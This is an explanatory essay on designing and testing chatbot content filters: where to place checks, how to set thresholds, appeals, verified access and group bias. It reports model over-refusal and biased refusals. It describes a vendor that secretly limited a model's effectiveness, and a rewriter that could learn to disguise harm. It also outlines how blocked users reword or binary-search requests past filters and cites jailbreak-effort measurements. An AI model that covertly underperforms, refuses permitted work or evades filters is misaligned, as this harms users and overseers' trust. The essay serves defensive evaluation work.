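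None of these proofs gives an error rate. They show that some harmful messages can get past a filter, but a filter could still stop nearly everything that people actually send. They also don't cover filters that read the model's internal workings, as Anthropic's probe does. Such access lets a filter that needs little compute draw on what a much larger model has already computed, though it doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch everything.

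### The same words from different people

The question "How do I take the cot apart?" could come from a parent returning a recalled cot or from someone selling one to a buyer who doesn't know about the recall. The messages are identical, so a filter that sees only the text has to give them the same score.

More training data wouldn't help. If 200 people send this question and one of them is the reseller, the training set will contain 199 copies marked "allow" and one marked "block". The best score a classifier can learn for the question is 0.005, the proportion of senders who are resellers. Blocking the question would turn away 199 parents to stop one reseller, while answering it would help all 200 people. The better choice depends on how much harm the reseller could do, not on how well the classifier interprets the message. For some questions about chemical weapons, a company may reasonably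 decide to turn away 199 students to stop one person who would misuse the answer.

Information from outside the message can help the chatbot judge what the customer intends. An order number would show that the customer owns a cot from the shop, although the reseller may have bought one there too. The chatbot could also ask about the customer's intention. One of the instructions tested in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tells the model to ask a single clarifying question when a user's intention is unclear. But the reseller can give the same answer as the parent, that the cot is going back to the shop.

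## Choosing where the filter sits and what happens when it fires

No classifier can distinguish the parent from the reseller when both send the same question. But the operator can check something besides the question and choose a response that does less damage when the filter is wrong.

### Five places to check

An operator can check the request, the material the chatbot looks up, the answer or the account's history, and can also rely on the model's own refusals. The Chinese chat services that Ablove and colleagues tested, for example, blocked some questions as soon as users sent them and withdrew the answers to others.

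| Place | What the check can use | Delay and cost | Workarounds it can catch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The message, plus earlier ones if the operator supplies them | Small, and a block saves the cost of an answer | Spellings and names the filter can recognise | Wording that only the model can decipher |
| Retrieved material | Web pages and files the chatbot looks up | One check per document, sometimes in advance | Any rewording of the question | Facts the model learned in training |
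| Model's own refusal | The whole conversation | No separate check | Respellings and codes the model can decipher | False claims about purpose |
| Answer | The text the model writes | The user waits, or loses text already on screen | Rewordings that still lead to a forbidden answer | Answers in code |
| Account | Many conversations over time | Storage and review, often after the event | Repeated probing and requests split between chats | New accounts |

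A request filter is the only one of these that can stop a request before the chatbot has done anything, which matters when the chatbot can act as well as talk. If the furniture shop's chatbot could place orders, a check on its answer might come after the chatbot had ordered the recalled cot.

Controlling what the chatbot can look up may help the shop most. If staff remove the recalled cot from the catalogue the chatbot searches, the chatbot won't find it there, whether the user types "cot", "c0t", "baby's bed" or a question in French. Staff have to do this only once, and it adds no delay. They should leave the recall notice in place, or the parent will again fail to find the returns form. The method is weaker for a chatbot that searches the open web, because nobody can vet the pages in advance, and it does nothing about products the model learned about in training.

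A model can refuse requests without any extra component, but whether it refuses depends heavily on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full but refused the other because it sounded malicious.

A filter that checks answers is less sensitive to the wording of the question, because any answer that recommends the recalled cot has to identify it somehow. But chatbots display text as they write it, so the operator must either hold the text back until the check finishes or withdraw words the user has started to read.

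Only a check on the account can connect attempts that a user makes in separate chats. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI tools in biology, combines identity checks with continued monitoring, because identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't establish who is responsible. Checking accounts this way requires the operator to store conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, although nearly all the people whose conversations it stores have done nothing wrong.

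### Filtering requests or answers

Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared the effects of putting the same filter in different places. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with no outside filter, and people labelled the prompts and answers for harm. The researchers worked out what users would have seen if Microsoft's Azure filter had checked the prompts, the answers or both. In a fourth arrangement, another model rewrote answers the filter flagged.

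A result counted as useful if the user saw a harmless, relevant answer or a refusal that addressed the request. A standard block notice did not count.

| Filter on | Useful results | Harmful answers shown | Blocks | Blocks on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,175 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts | 598 | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Answers | 1,071 | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 573 | 12 | 651 | 65 |
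| Answers, with rewriting | 1,188 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Compared with filtering answers alone, filtering both prompts and answers prevented 18 more harmful answers but lost 498 useful results, or about 28 for each harmful answer prevented. Most of the loss came from prompts that annotators had rated harmful. The models usually handled these safely, often explaining why they refused, and the prompt filter replaced that reply with a standard notice. The gap was much smaller for harmless prompts, of which the prompt filter blocked 41 and the answer filter blocked 26. The lost replies can still matter. For example, a prompt from someone who writes about hurting themselves may count as harmful, but a supportive answer would serve them better than a notice.

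The answer filter wasn't accurate either. It missed 30 of the 46 harmful answers, and only 16 of the 120 answers it blocked were harmful. It did well mainly because it blocked the models' own safe replies less often. An operator whose model rarely refuses anything could get a very different result.

The three setups ranked in the same order in a second test with 5,654 public prompts, GPT-5 and a different filter. Filtering answers gave useful results 92.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for filtering prompts and 83.2% for filtering both. It also let harmful answers through most often, at 0.62%, compared with 0.28% for filtering prompts and 0.19% for filtering both.

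The choice matters far less per request on ordinary traffic. In a replay of 150,454 real inputs from two days, using only the answer filter instead of both filters would have blocked about 38 fewer harmless prompts and shown about two more harmful answers. An automatic grader labeled the prompts and answers, and privacy rules prevented anyone from checking its labels by hand.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an operator first decide how many harmful answers it can accept and then choose the most useful arrangement within that limit. In the first test, an operator that could accept harmful answers in 2.4% of cases would filter answers, one that could accept only 1.3% would filter prompts, and one that could accept only 1% would filter both. None of the arrangements would meet a stricter limit.

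The study covered single messages, so nobody reworded a prompt after a block. An answer filter might do relatively better against people who reword their prompts, since they control the question more directly than the answer, but the study didn't test this. It also used each filter in every position, although both were designed mainly for short texts that resemble prompts.

### Rewriting the answer

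Rewriting produced a usable reply for most of the answers that the filter would otherwise have blocked. A small model turned each flagged answer into either a safer version or a refusal that addressed the request, and the filter then checked the result. Users would have seen 117 of these rewrites, and reviewers judged all of them safe and relevant. Thirty harmful answers remained because the filter had never flagged them.

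The rewriter rewords an answer to get it past the filter, much as users reword a blocked request. In the public version of the system, the researchers tuned the rewriter's instructions with a score that gave 60% of the weight to passing the filter, 30% to relevance and only 10% to a separate check for harm. A rewriter tuned this way could learn to disguise harmful content instead of removing it, so an operator needs people to read a sample of the rewritten answers.

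The label "useful" also included very different kinds of rewrites. Of the 109 rewrites the researchers read closely, 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words. The other 37 kept the substance of the answer but were about a third shorter than the originals. Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out the crisis line that the original answer had given, and neither the harm score nor the relevance score detected this.

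The fastest version took about half a second to rewrite an answer. Versions that first used a large language model to classify the request took up to about 14 seconds, and those that used GPT-5 to rewrite the answer took even longer.

### Training a model to give partial answers

OpenAI builds a similar step into the model itself with a method called safe completion, which Yuan and colleagues used to train GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. OpenAI now bases the training rule on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the request seeks advice on wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves work, for example, gets a broad overview of well-known methods.

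During training, a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose the shop scored replies to "Which cot should I buy?" this way. A reply that recommends the recalled cot might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. "I can't help with that" might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains how to check a cot against the recall list and gives the sales team's number might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the scores means that helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation, and that a flat refusal earns less than a safe, useful reply.

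OpenAI tested safe completion on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. It compared o3 with GPT-5 and, in a fairer comparison, two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the second comparison, safe completion made answers safer when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose, but made little difference to safety when the request was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. OpenAI also found that the remaining mistakes were less severe and the answers more helpful. However, it averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the averages for the two models cover different sets of answers.

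Under safe completion, a more innocent wording gains a user little if the model withholds the same details however they ask. Wording still matters when a user openly states a wish to do harm, because the model then refuses to give even general information. A user who hides that wish still gets the general answer, but it contains only information that the rule allows anyway.

A partial answer can also leave users unsure where the limit is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) therefore keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

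### Handing the request to a weaker model

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sent some requests for Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. Classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 handled these requests, and the user received a notice. Developers can also set Fable 5 to refuse them, as *Behold Mythos!* explains.

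The method makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. A student who asks about cell division still gets a good answer, while someone planning an attack gets less help than Fable 5 could give. This makes false positives less harmful, so the operator can use a more cautious filter.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. At launch, Anthropic reported that it diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average included people who never mentioned biology. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In its own tests, this cut biology diversions by about 85%, mainly for everyday questions about subjects such as symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still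 went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

A diverted user has less reason to try again than a blocked one, because they have an answer. The shop has no weaker, safer model to divert users to, but it could hand difficult questions to staff.

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by removing the relevant material from its training data. This suits models that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Users can't extract knowledge the model lacks by rewording their requests, but the model also can't offer that knowledge to people with good uses for it, such as those who defend computer systems.

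### Silent limits, warnings and strikes

Anthropic at first treated requests to help develop the most advanced language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's technical documentation, which said that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user. This may appeal to an operator because users who don't know about a limit have no reason to look for a way past it. But innocent users who aren't told may spend hours looking for a fault in their own work. They may also suspect a hidden limit when the model has only made a mistake.

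Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company changed course the day after launch, replacing the hidden limit with a handover to an Opus model, like the one it used for other subjects.

Warnings and strikes apply to the account instead of the request. Unlike a simple block, they discourage probing, but they also let a filter's mistakes accumulate against a user. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, and the operator suspends an account after three blocks. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests can expect five wrong blocks and has about an 88% chance of suspension, assuming the errors are independent. Rewording makes this worse, because a parent who tries three ways of asking about a return could collect three strikes for one question.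 An operator can avoid this by having a person review blocks before they count as strikes.

### How much to explain

If the shop's chatbot told users that it had blocked the word "cot", both the parent and the reseller would know what to change. If the notice were vague, neither would learn from it which word was blocked.

There is good evidence that vague notices harm ordinary users. On Reddit, Gao and colleagues found complaints about unclear explanations for five of the six products they studied. Users of three products also complained that the published rules were vague. One Midjourney user couldn't tell from a rule against nudity and "fixation on the naked breast" whether a male torso was allowed. A user of ChatGPT's image generator objected that they couldn't know which words were banned, even though each mistake counted towards a hidden limit.

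The evidence that vague notices make filters harder to evade is less direct. Commenters on the Sora videos shared wording they believed got past the filter, and some of the Roblox users tried one variant after another to learn what the filter allowed. Telling them exactly why they were blocked would presumably have saved both groups some effort. But none of these studies varied the explanation and counted who got through, so they don't show how much a vague notice helps.

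Withholding the reason for a block probably does little to protect a simple filter, because the block itself reveals information. If one listed word in a 16-word message triggers a filter, testing half of the remaining words at a time will identify it in four attempts. A script can do this in seconds, while the parent is likely to give up. Anthropic tests Fable 5 with an automated attacker that restarts or returns to an earlier point whenever it is blocked, for up to 400 turns, so the company evidently expects serious attackers to learn from blocks that come with no explanation. A classifier that weighs the whole message is harder to map this way, so an exact explanation of its boundary would help an attacker more.

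The shop can avoid much of the problem by telling customers where to go instead of why the filter stopped them. A message such as "I can't advise on choosing a cot. For returns, use this form" gives the parent what they need while revealing almost nothing new to the reseller. For a more dangerous subject, the operator can name the general category without revealing the score or what triggered the filter. Any reason the chatbot gives should come from the filter, because the chatbot may invent one if it doesn't have that information.

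### Appeals

When a filter wrongly blocks something, the user needs someone who can correct the mistake. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 14 AI products in late 2024, and only five clearly described an appeal outside the courts. Most of those appeals covered restrictions on an account, not a blocked request or a deleted picture. Only three policies mentioned a way to give feedback on a questionable block, while 12 made users responsible for both what they typed and what the product generated.

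All 14 companies are based in the United States, and the researchers read the policies from American internet addresses, so users elsewhere may have had other rights. A policy that allowed appeals also didn't guarantee that they worked. One person waited five months to recover an OpenAI account, and a Midjourney user who appealed was told that the "AI moderator" still flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules. A second automatic check of the same text can help only if it has information or capabilities that the first lacked.

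Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts and may also let people appeal by proving their identity. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, the identity option applies mainly to accounts flagged for possible fraud. It helps people who can produce the documents, but these don't show that a classifier misread a prompt.

### Verified access for professionals

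Some companies now relax their filters for people who can prove what they do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that find and fix a weakness also help someone exploit it. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

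| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building tools for this | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main requirements | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure accounts | Also background checks and evidence such as certificates, accreditation or past test reports | Also authority to test such systems and a list of tasks the Red Team level doesn't allow |
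| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None; the US government takes part |

Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval doesn't guarantee an answer, because the filters still stop some permitted work.

The program excludes free-plan users. Independent researchers can't get the two higher levels, however skilled they are, and a testing firm less than a year old will struggle to qualify for Red Team access unless it has a recognised credential. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems must apply again for each service. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Rejected applicants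 can reapply after seven days.

Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Digital licences, temporary papers and student cards don't count, which excludes people who have nothing else. A separate company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on this information. Members must normally let Anthropic keep their conversations too, so a security researcher reveals their work as well as their identity. Some organisations are exempt from this retention requirement.

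Access for biologists came later and depends more on institutions. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited professional biologists and chemists to its Opus models and had only begun to enrol people in a program for the stronger ones. When Anthropic released a later model, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* directed researchers to a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI asks biology applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research has to fit their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

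*Know Your Scientist* defends relying on institutions because universities and laboratories already vet researchers when they hire and train them, and review their work for safety and ethics. Relying on institutions saves the AI company from repeating those checks, but it shuts out people no institution has vetted, such as amateur biologists and scientists between jobs, and favours researchers whose employer can afford a contract.

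### Age checks and personal settings

An operator that allows adult material needs to know only that the user is old enough. An identity document reveals much more, and creates a risk that a leak will connect someone's name to their sexual requests. An outside company can reduce this risk by checking the document and telling the operator only that the user is over 18. Estimating age from a selfie or writing style avoids the need for a document, but turns away some adults who seem younger and admits some teenagers who seem older.

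If a rule protects only the user, the operator can let the user set it. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* presents a browser extension that lets people describe in ordinary language what they don't want to see. It then blurs, redraws or rewrites that part of a post and marks the change. The researchers first interviewed 12 people whose triggers no general rule would cover, including one with a phobia of centipedes and one who had recently had a miscarriage. In two later studies, users felt safer and more in control with the extension. But they had to tell the software about fears and losses they might not have told their friends.

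The furniture shop could offer a similar filter to a customer who has lost a baby and doesn't want the chatbot to suggest cots. Nobody would have a reason to get around that filter, because the customer could switch it off. The recall needs a different kind of rule, because the person in danger is the reseller's customer, who isn't in the conversation.

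## Setting the threshold and testing against people who reword

Wherever a classifier sits, the operator has to choose its threshold. Because most requests break no rule, most of what a filter blocks can be acceptable even if its error rates are low.

### When most requests are harmless

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) break a rule. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. That gives 4,750 correct blocks and 19,900 wrong ones, so the filter's precision (the share of blocks that are correct) is about 19%. If 5% of the requests broke a rule, the same filter would make 47,500 correct blocks and 19,000 wrong ones, and its precision would be about 71%.

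Precision also drops on real posts when few of them are unsafe. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers had labelled by hand. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 84% were unsafe, and four leading models had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88. Among 1,000 random posts, only 2.7% were unsafe, and the same models' precision was between 0.31 and 0.55.

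The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because flagging every post in the first group would have given a precision of 0.84. The published rates imply that the models wrongly flagged roughly 70% of the safe posts in that group, many of which were presumably borderline, but less than 4% of the safe posts in the random group. The models also caught a smaller share of the unsafe posts in the random group, though there were only 27 of these. An operator therefore can't expect the precision measured on a test set full of violations to hold on its own traffic.

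### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces wrong blocks and increases misses. The table shows four settings of the filter in the example, assuming the scores of harmless and rule-breaking requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| Harmless requests blocked | Wrong blocks | Rule-breaking requests caught | Misses | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 73% | 1,360 | 79% |
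| 0.5% | 4,975 | 87% | 650 | 47% |
| 2% | 19,900 | 95% | 250 | 19% |
| 5% | 49,750 | 98% | 100 | 9% |

Going from 0.1% to 0.5% in the table blocks about six more harmless requests for each extra rule-breaking request caught. The next step down blocks 37 more, and the last about 200. An operator can choose a threshold by deciding how many harmless requests it would block to stop one more rule-breaking request. A company that guards information about chemical weapons might accept 200. The furniture shop might accept six, or even 37 because a faulty cot can injure a baby, but it has less reason to accept 200 when staff can take the cot out of the catalogue instead.

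Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold. At the 2% setting, the filter classifies 98% of requests correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would be correct on 99.5%.

Some filters give the operator little to adjust. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of test data for filters, notes that many commercial services don't reveal explicit scores, so their customers can't draw up a table like this one. Other classifiers give nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that its own filter did this, which made it impossible to tune the threshold for a very low false-positive rate.

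The same filter could still identify its doubtful cases. When it referred the half of cases it was least confident about for a second check, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Half of all traffic is far too much for human reviewers, but a larger classifier could check it.

### What repetition does to the odds

Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter. A user who tried ten rewordings would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similarly, someone who sends 50 harmless requests to a filter with a 2% false-positive rate has a 64% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

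The 40% figure could be much too high or much too low, because real tries aren't independent. Rewordings of one request share a meaning, so a filter that blocks the first will often block the next. In the extreme case, 5% of forbidden requests would pass in any wording and the rest in none, and ten tries would succeed only 5% of the time. But people also learn from blocks and from one another. If the chance of passing rose by five percentage points with each try, from 5% to 50%, ten tries would succeed 97% of the time.

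Wrong blocks also cluster, because some people keep asking about subjects that the filter often blocks by mistake. A filter might wrongly block half the requests from 4% of users, perhaps nurses and crime writers, and none from anyone else. The average rate would still be 2%, but only about 4% of users would get a wrong block in 50 requests, and each of them would get about 25. The 64% figure would then greatly overstate the share of users affected and would not show how often those users are blocked.

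### Why a fixed test set flatters a filter

The usual way to test a filter is to send it each prompt on a fixed list once. This doesn't show whether the filter still works when a blocked user rewords the prompt and tries again. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted.

Developers may also have trained a filter on the prompts in a public test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because the accuracy of one of IBM's guard models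 fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

A test can also overstate a filter's benefit by counting refusals the chatbot would have made anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that one defence had a significant benefit in three of four test settings or in none, depending on what text the researchers let the defence read during scoring. Testers should also run every prompt with the filter switched off, and give the filter only the information it would have in normal use.

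A fixed test set is still useful for comparing two versions of a filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper about a filter in commercial use, draws its main tests from real traffic, keeps them separate from the training examples, and measures both misses and wrong blocks.

### Testing with people who adapt

In adaptive testing, people or programs try to get past a filter and change their attempts after seeing what it blocked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading AI models this way. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough.

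The furniture shop should test whether its chatbot ever recommends the recalled cot. If it tests whether the chatbot discusses cots at all, it will count a conversation that leads a parent to the returns form as a filter failure.

The people who built a filter are poor testers, because they tend to try the workarounds they have thought of. The shop could ask staff from other departments, a few parents, and speakers of each language its customers use to test its filter. A company that guards more dangerous information also needs subject experts, experienced outside testers and automated attacks. Some testers should know how the filter works, because determined users may find out.

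The operator should decide in advance how much time and how many tries to give each tester, and log every attempt. It can then report the share of goals that testers reached within one, ten and 100 tries. Even if 100 independent tries all fail, the chance of success per try could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate someone who tried ten times would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

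A wording that gets past the filter once shouldn't count as a full success, because a chatbot's answers vary. Testers should repeat the wording in new chats and try it on related requests. The operator can then report one-off successes separately from methods that work reliably.

Someone also has to check whether the answer was useful, because a model may misread a disguised question or give an answer that is wrong or too vague to follow. A subject expert should grade each answer without knowing who obtained it or how, using a list of required facts written before the test. The grader can compare it with an unfiltered model's answer to the plain question, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and with what a web search would find. For dangerous subjects, only authorised experts should see these answers. At the shop, any member of staff could check whether the chatbot had recommended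 the recalled cot.

Some testers should have harmless goals, such as returning a cot. If these testers need four tries on average and the testers who want buying advice need five, the filter hinders parents nearly as much as the people it was meant to stop.

To turn the results into a decision, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests estimating how much effort someone with bad intentions would need to get past the safeguards. The developer combines this with estimates of how many people would try and how much harm they could do, then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This check is only as reliable as the estimates, which are much harder to test than the filter.

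### What recent tests found

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that the team needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI describes a 40-fold increase of this kind for requests about biological misuse. The ten-minute attack was already public, so the comparison partly reflects what the team knew beforehand. Even so, the team has found a reusable way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

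A model's safeguards are also stronger on some subjects than on others. The team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards, not to smarter models. A company that reports results only for its best-defended subject will therefore give a misleading picture of the rest.

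The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. In July 2026, the estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a way past either would cost more than $14,000.

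FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, which makes the ranking fair, but it left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Skilled attackers who learn from each attempt could probably spend less. FAR.AI calls the results a floor and says they don't certify any model as safe.

### Measuring over-blocking

Testing a filter on harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones shows what kinds of mistakes it makes. The shop could write 50 questions about cot sheets, camp beds and returns, and run them through the filter after every change.

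To find out how often the filter wrongly blocks real customers, the operator needs a random sample of blocked traffic. If reviewers read 400 of the 24,650 blocks in the first example and judged 76 correct, the operator could estimate that 19% of all blocks were correct, give or take four percentage points. The reviewers need to know the purpose of the rule, and they will judge more independently if they can't see the filter's score.

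To measure misses, which are harder to find, the operator needs a separate sample of requests that the filter allowed. In the example, 250 of the 975,350 allowed requests are misses, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 77% of the time. The operator can sample more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold and adjust the estimate to compensate. The sample should still include some low-scoring requests, because those contain the violations that the filter doesn't recognise at all.

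*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows why both samples matter. When Bluesky labelled a post as harmful, it was usually right, but it labelled only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. Its precision also varied by category, and only 51% of its "rude" labels were correct.

Appeals are easy to count but hard to interpret, because many people with a good case never appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. In its example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and restores 47,000 after appeals. If those restorations were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, which is above the platform's target of 3%. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the restorations were mistakes.

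A low number of successful appeals may mean that the filter is accurate, but it may also mean that users don't know they can appeal or that the company rejects good appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewing disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to contest bad ones.

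Appeals reveal little about how many account bans are wrong. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. That is 4% of the appealed bans but only 0.14% of all bans. The true share of wrong bans could be anywhere above 0.14%, and even this minimum is approximate because some appeals may concern earlier bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. If at least 0.14% of those were also wrong, more than 15,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned.

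The operator can also count sessions in which a user rewords a request soon after a block. The count includes people who would never appeal, but it doesn't distinguish a parent who wants the returns form from a shopper who wants buying advice. If such sessions double in a month, the filter may be blocking more harmless requests, or more people may be probing it.

The count is most useful for choosing which sessions to review. Suppose reviewers read 100 of them and find that 70 are about returns, 10 are requests for advice on buying a cot, and 20 are unclear. The shop should then let questions about returns through. It should also report the 20 unclear cases separately, because guessing how to classify them could change the estimated error rate considerably.

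### Who gets wrongly blocked

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) compared moderation tools from OpenAI, Google, Google's Jigsaw unit, Meta and Anthropic on more than 560,000 texts, ranging from online comments to summaries of films and television episodes. For texts about each of nine groups, such as women, LGBT people and disabled people, the researchers divided a tool's false-positive rate by its overall false-positive rate. A result of 2 means that the tool wrongly flagged texts about that group twice as often as average. For tools that return scores instead of verdicts, they compared typical scores on harmless texts.

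Most of the tools had a result of 2 or 3 for at least one group. Jigsaw's did best, with a worst result of 1.58, for LGBT people. Every tool did badly on texts about non-Christian religions. The tools often flagged texts for reasons that matched stereotypes, such as self-harm for disability and hate for non-Christian religions. The problem extended beyond minorities. In the data that was mostly film and television summaries, Anthropic's tool wrongly flagged about 25% of the texts about men, compared with 8% overall.

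Summaries about men may contain more violence, so these ratios don't prove that the mention of a group caused the flags. Short phrases that differed only in the identity word gave clearer evidence. OpenAI's tool flagged almost no harmless phrases about most groups, but it flagged phrases about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate. OpenAI had trained the tool on artificial sentences of this kind, but this evidently didn't solve the problem for every group.

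*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) examines whether the way users describe themselves affects how often a model refuses their requests. In June 2024, the researchers sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Before most requests, an invented user briefly introduced themselves, mentioning their politics, age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. The researchers used only requests that the model had refused after some introductions and answered after others, so the refusal rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

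The model refused 76% of conservative-leaning requests from liberal users and 44% of those from conservative users. For liberal-leaning requests, it refused 40% from liberal users and 68% from conservative users. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles in every category of request.

When the requests were for forbidden information, the model refused women more often than men, and Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups. This result is weaker because each group had only five introductions, all written by ChatGPT, and two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on these requests. The political requests didn't have this problem. The study can't show how newer models behave, but an operator can run the same basic test by keeping the request the same and changing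 only what the user says about themselves.

Later audits of other tools found similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial services and found that they relied heavily on words for identity groups. They missed hateful messages that avoided these words, especially messages about LGBTQIA+ and disabled people. They also over-blocked dialect, replies opposing hate speech, and reclaimed slurs. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that automatic moderation on the video streaming site Twitch flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting.

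*Safety-Flag* (2026) gives examples of both errors in newer language models. A person's harmless statement about themselves triggered a false alarm, and a model that rarely raised false alarms let through a demand to exclude disabled children from public schools. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but could miss more of the harms they weren't designed to detect.

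A filter can therefore make both errors with the same group, blocking harmless statements by its members and letting through abuse aimed at them. Changing the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other. To reduce both, the developer needs better training examples, and the operator needs separate error rates for each group to check whether the new examples helped.

### The figures an owner should have

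The European Union already requires online platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations caught) of their automated removals. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of removals it didn't reverse, and improve the figure by rejecting more appeals. The rules also don't require a target to be set in advance, so a platform can publish a poor result without missing one.

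A filter's owner should be able to produce the following figures for each rule and language. If there is too little data to calculate a figure, the owner should say so instead of reporting no problem.

- The targets for wrong blocks and misses, and the date when the owner set them
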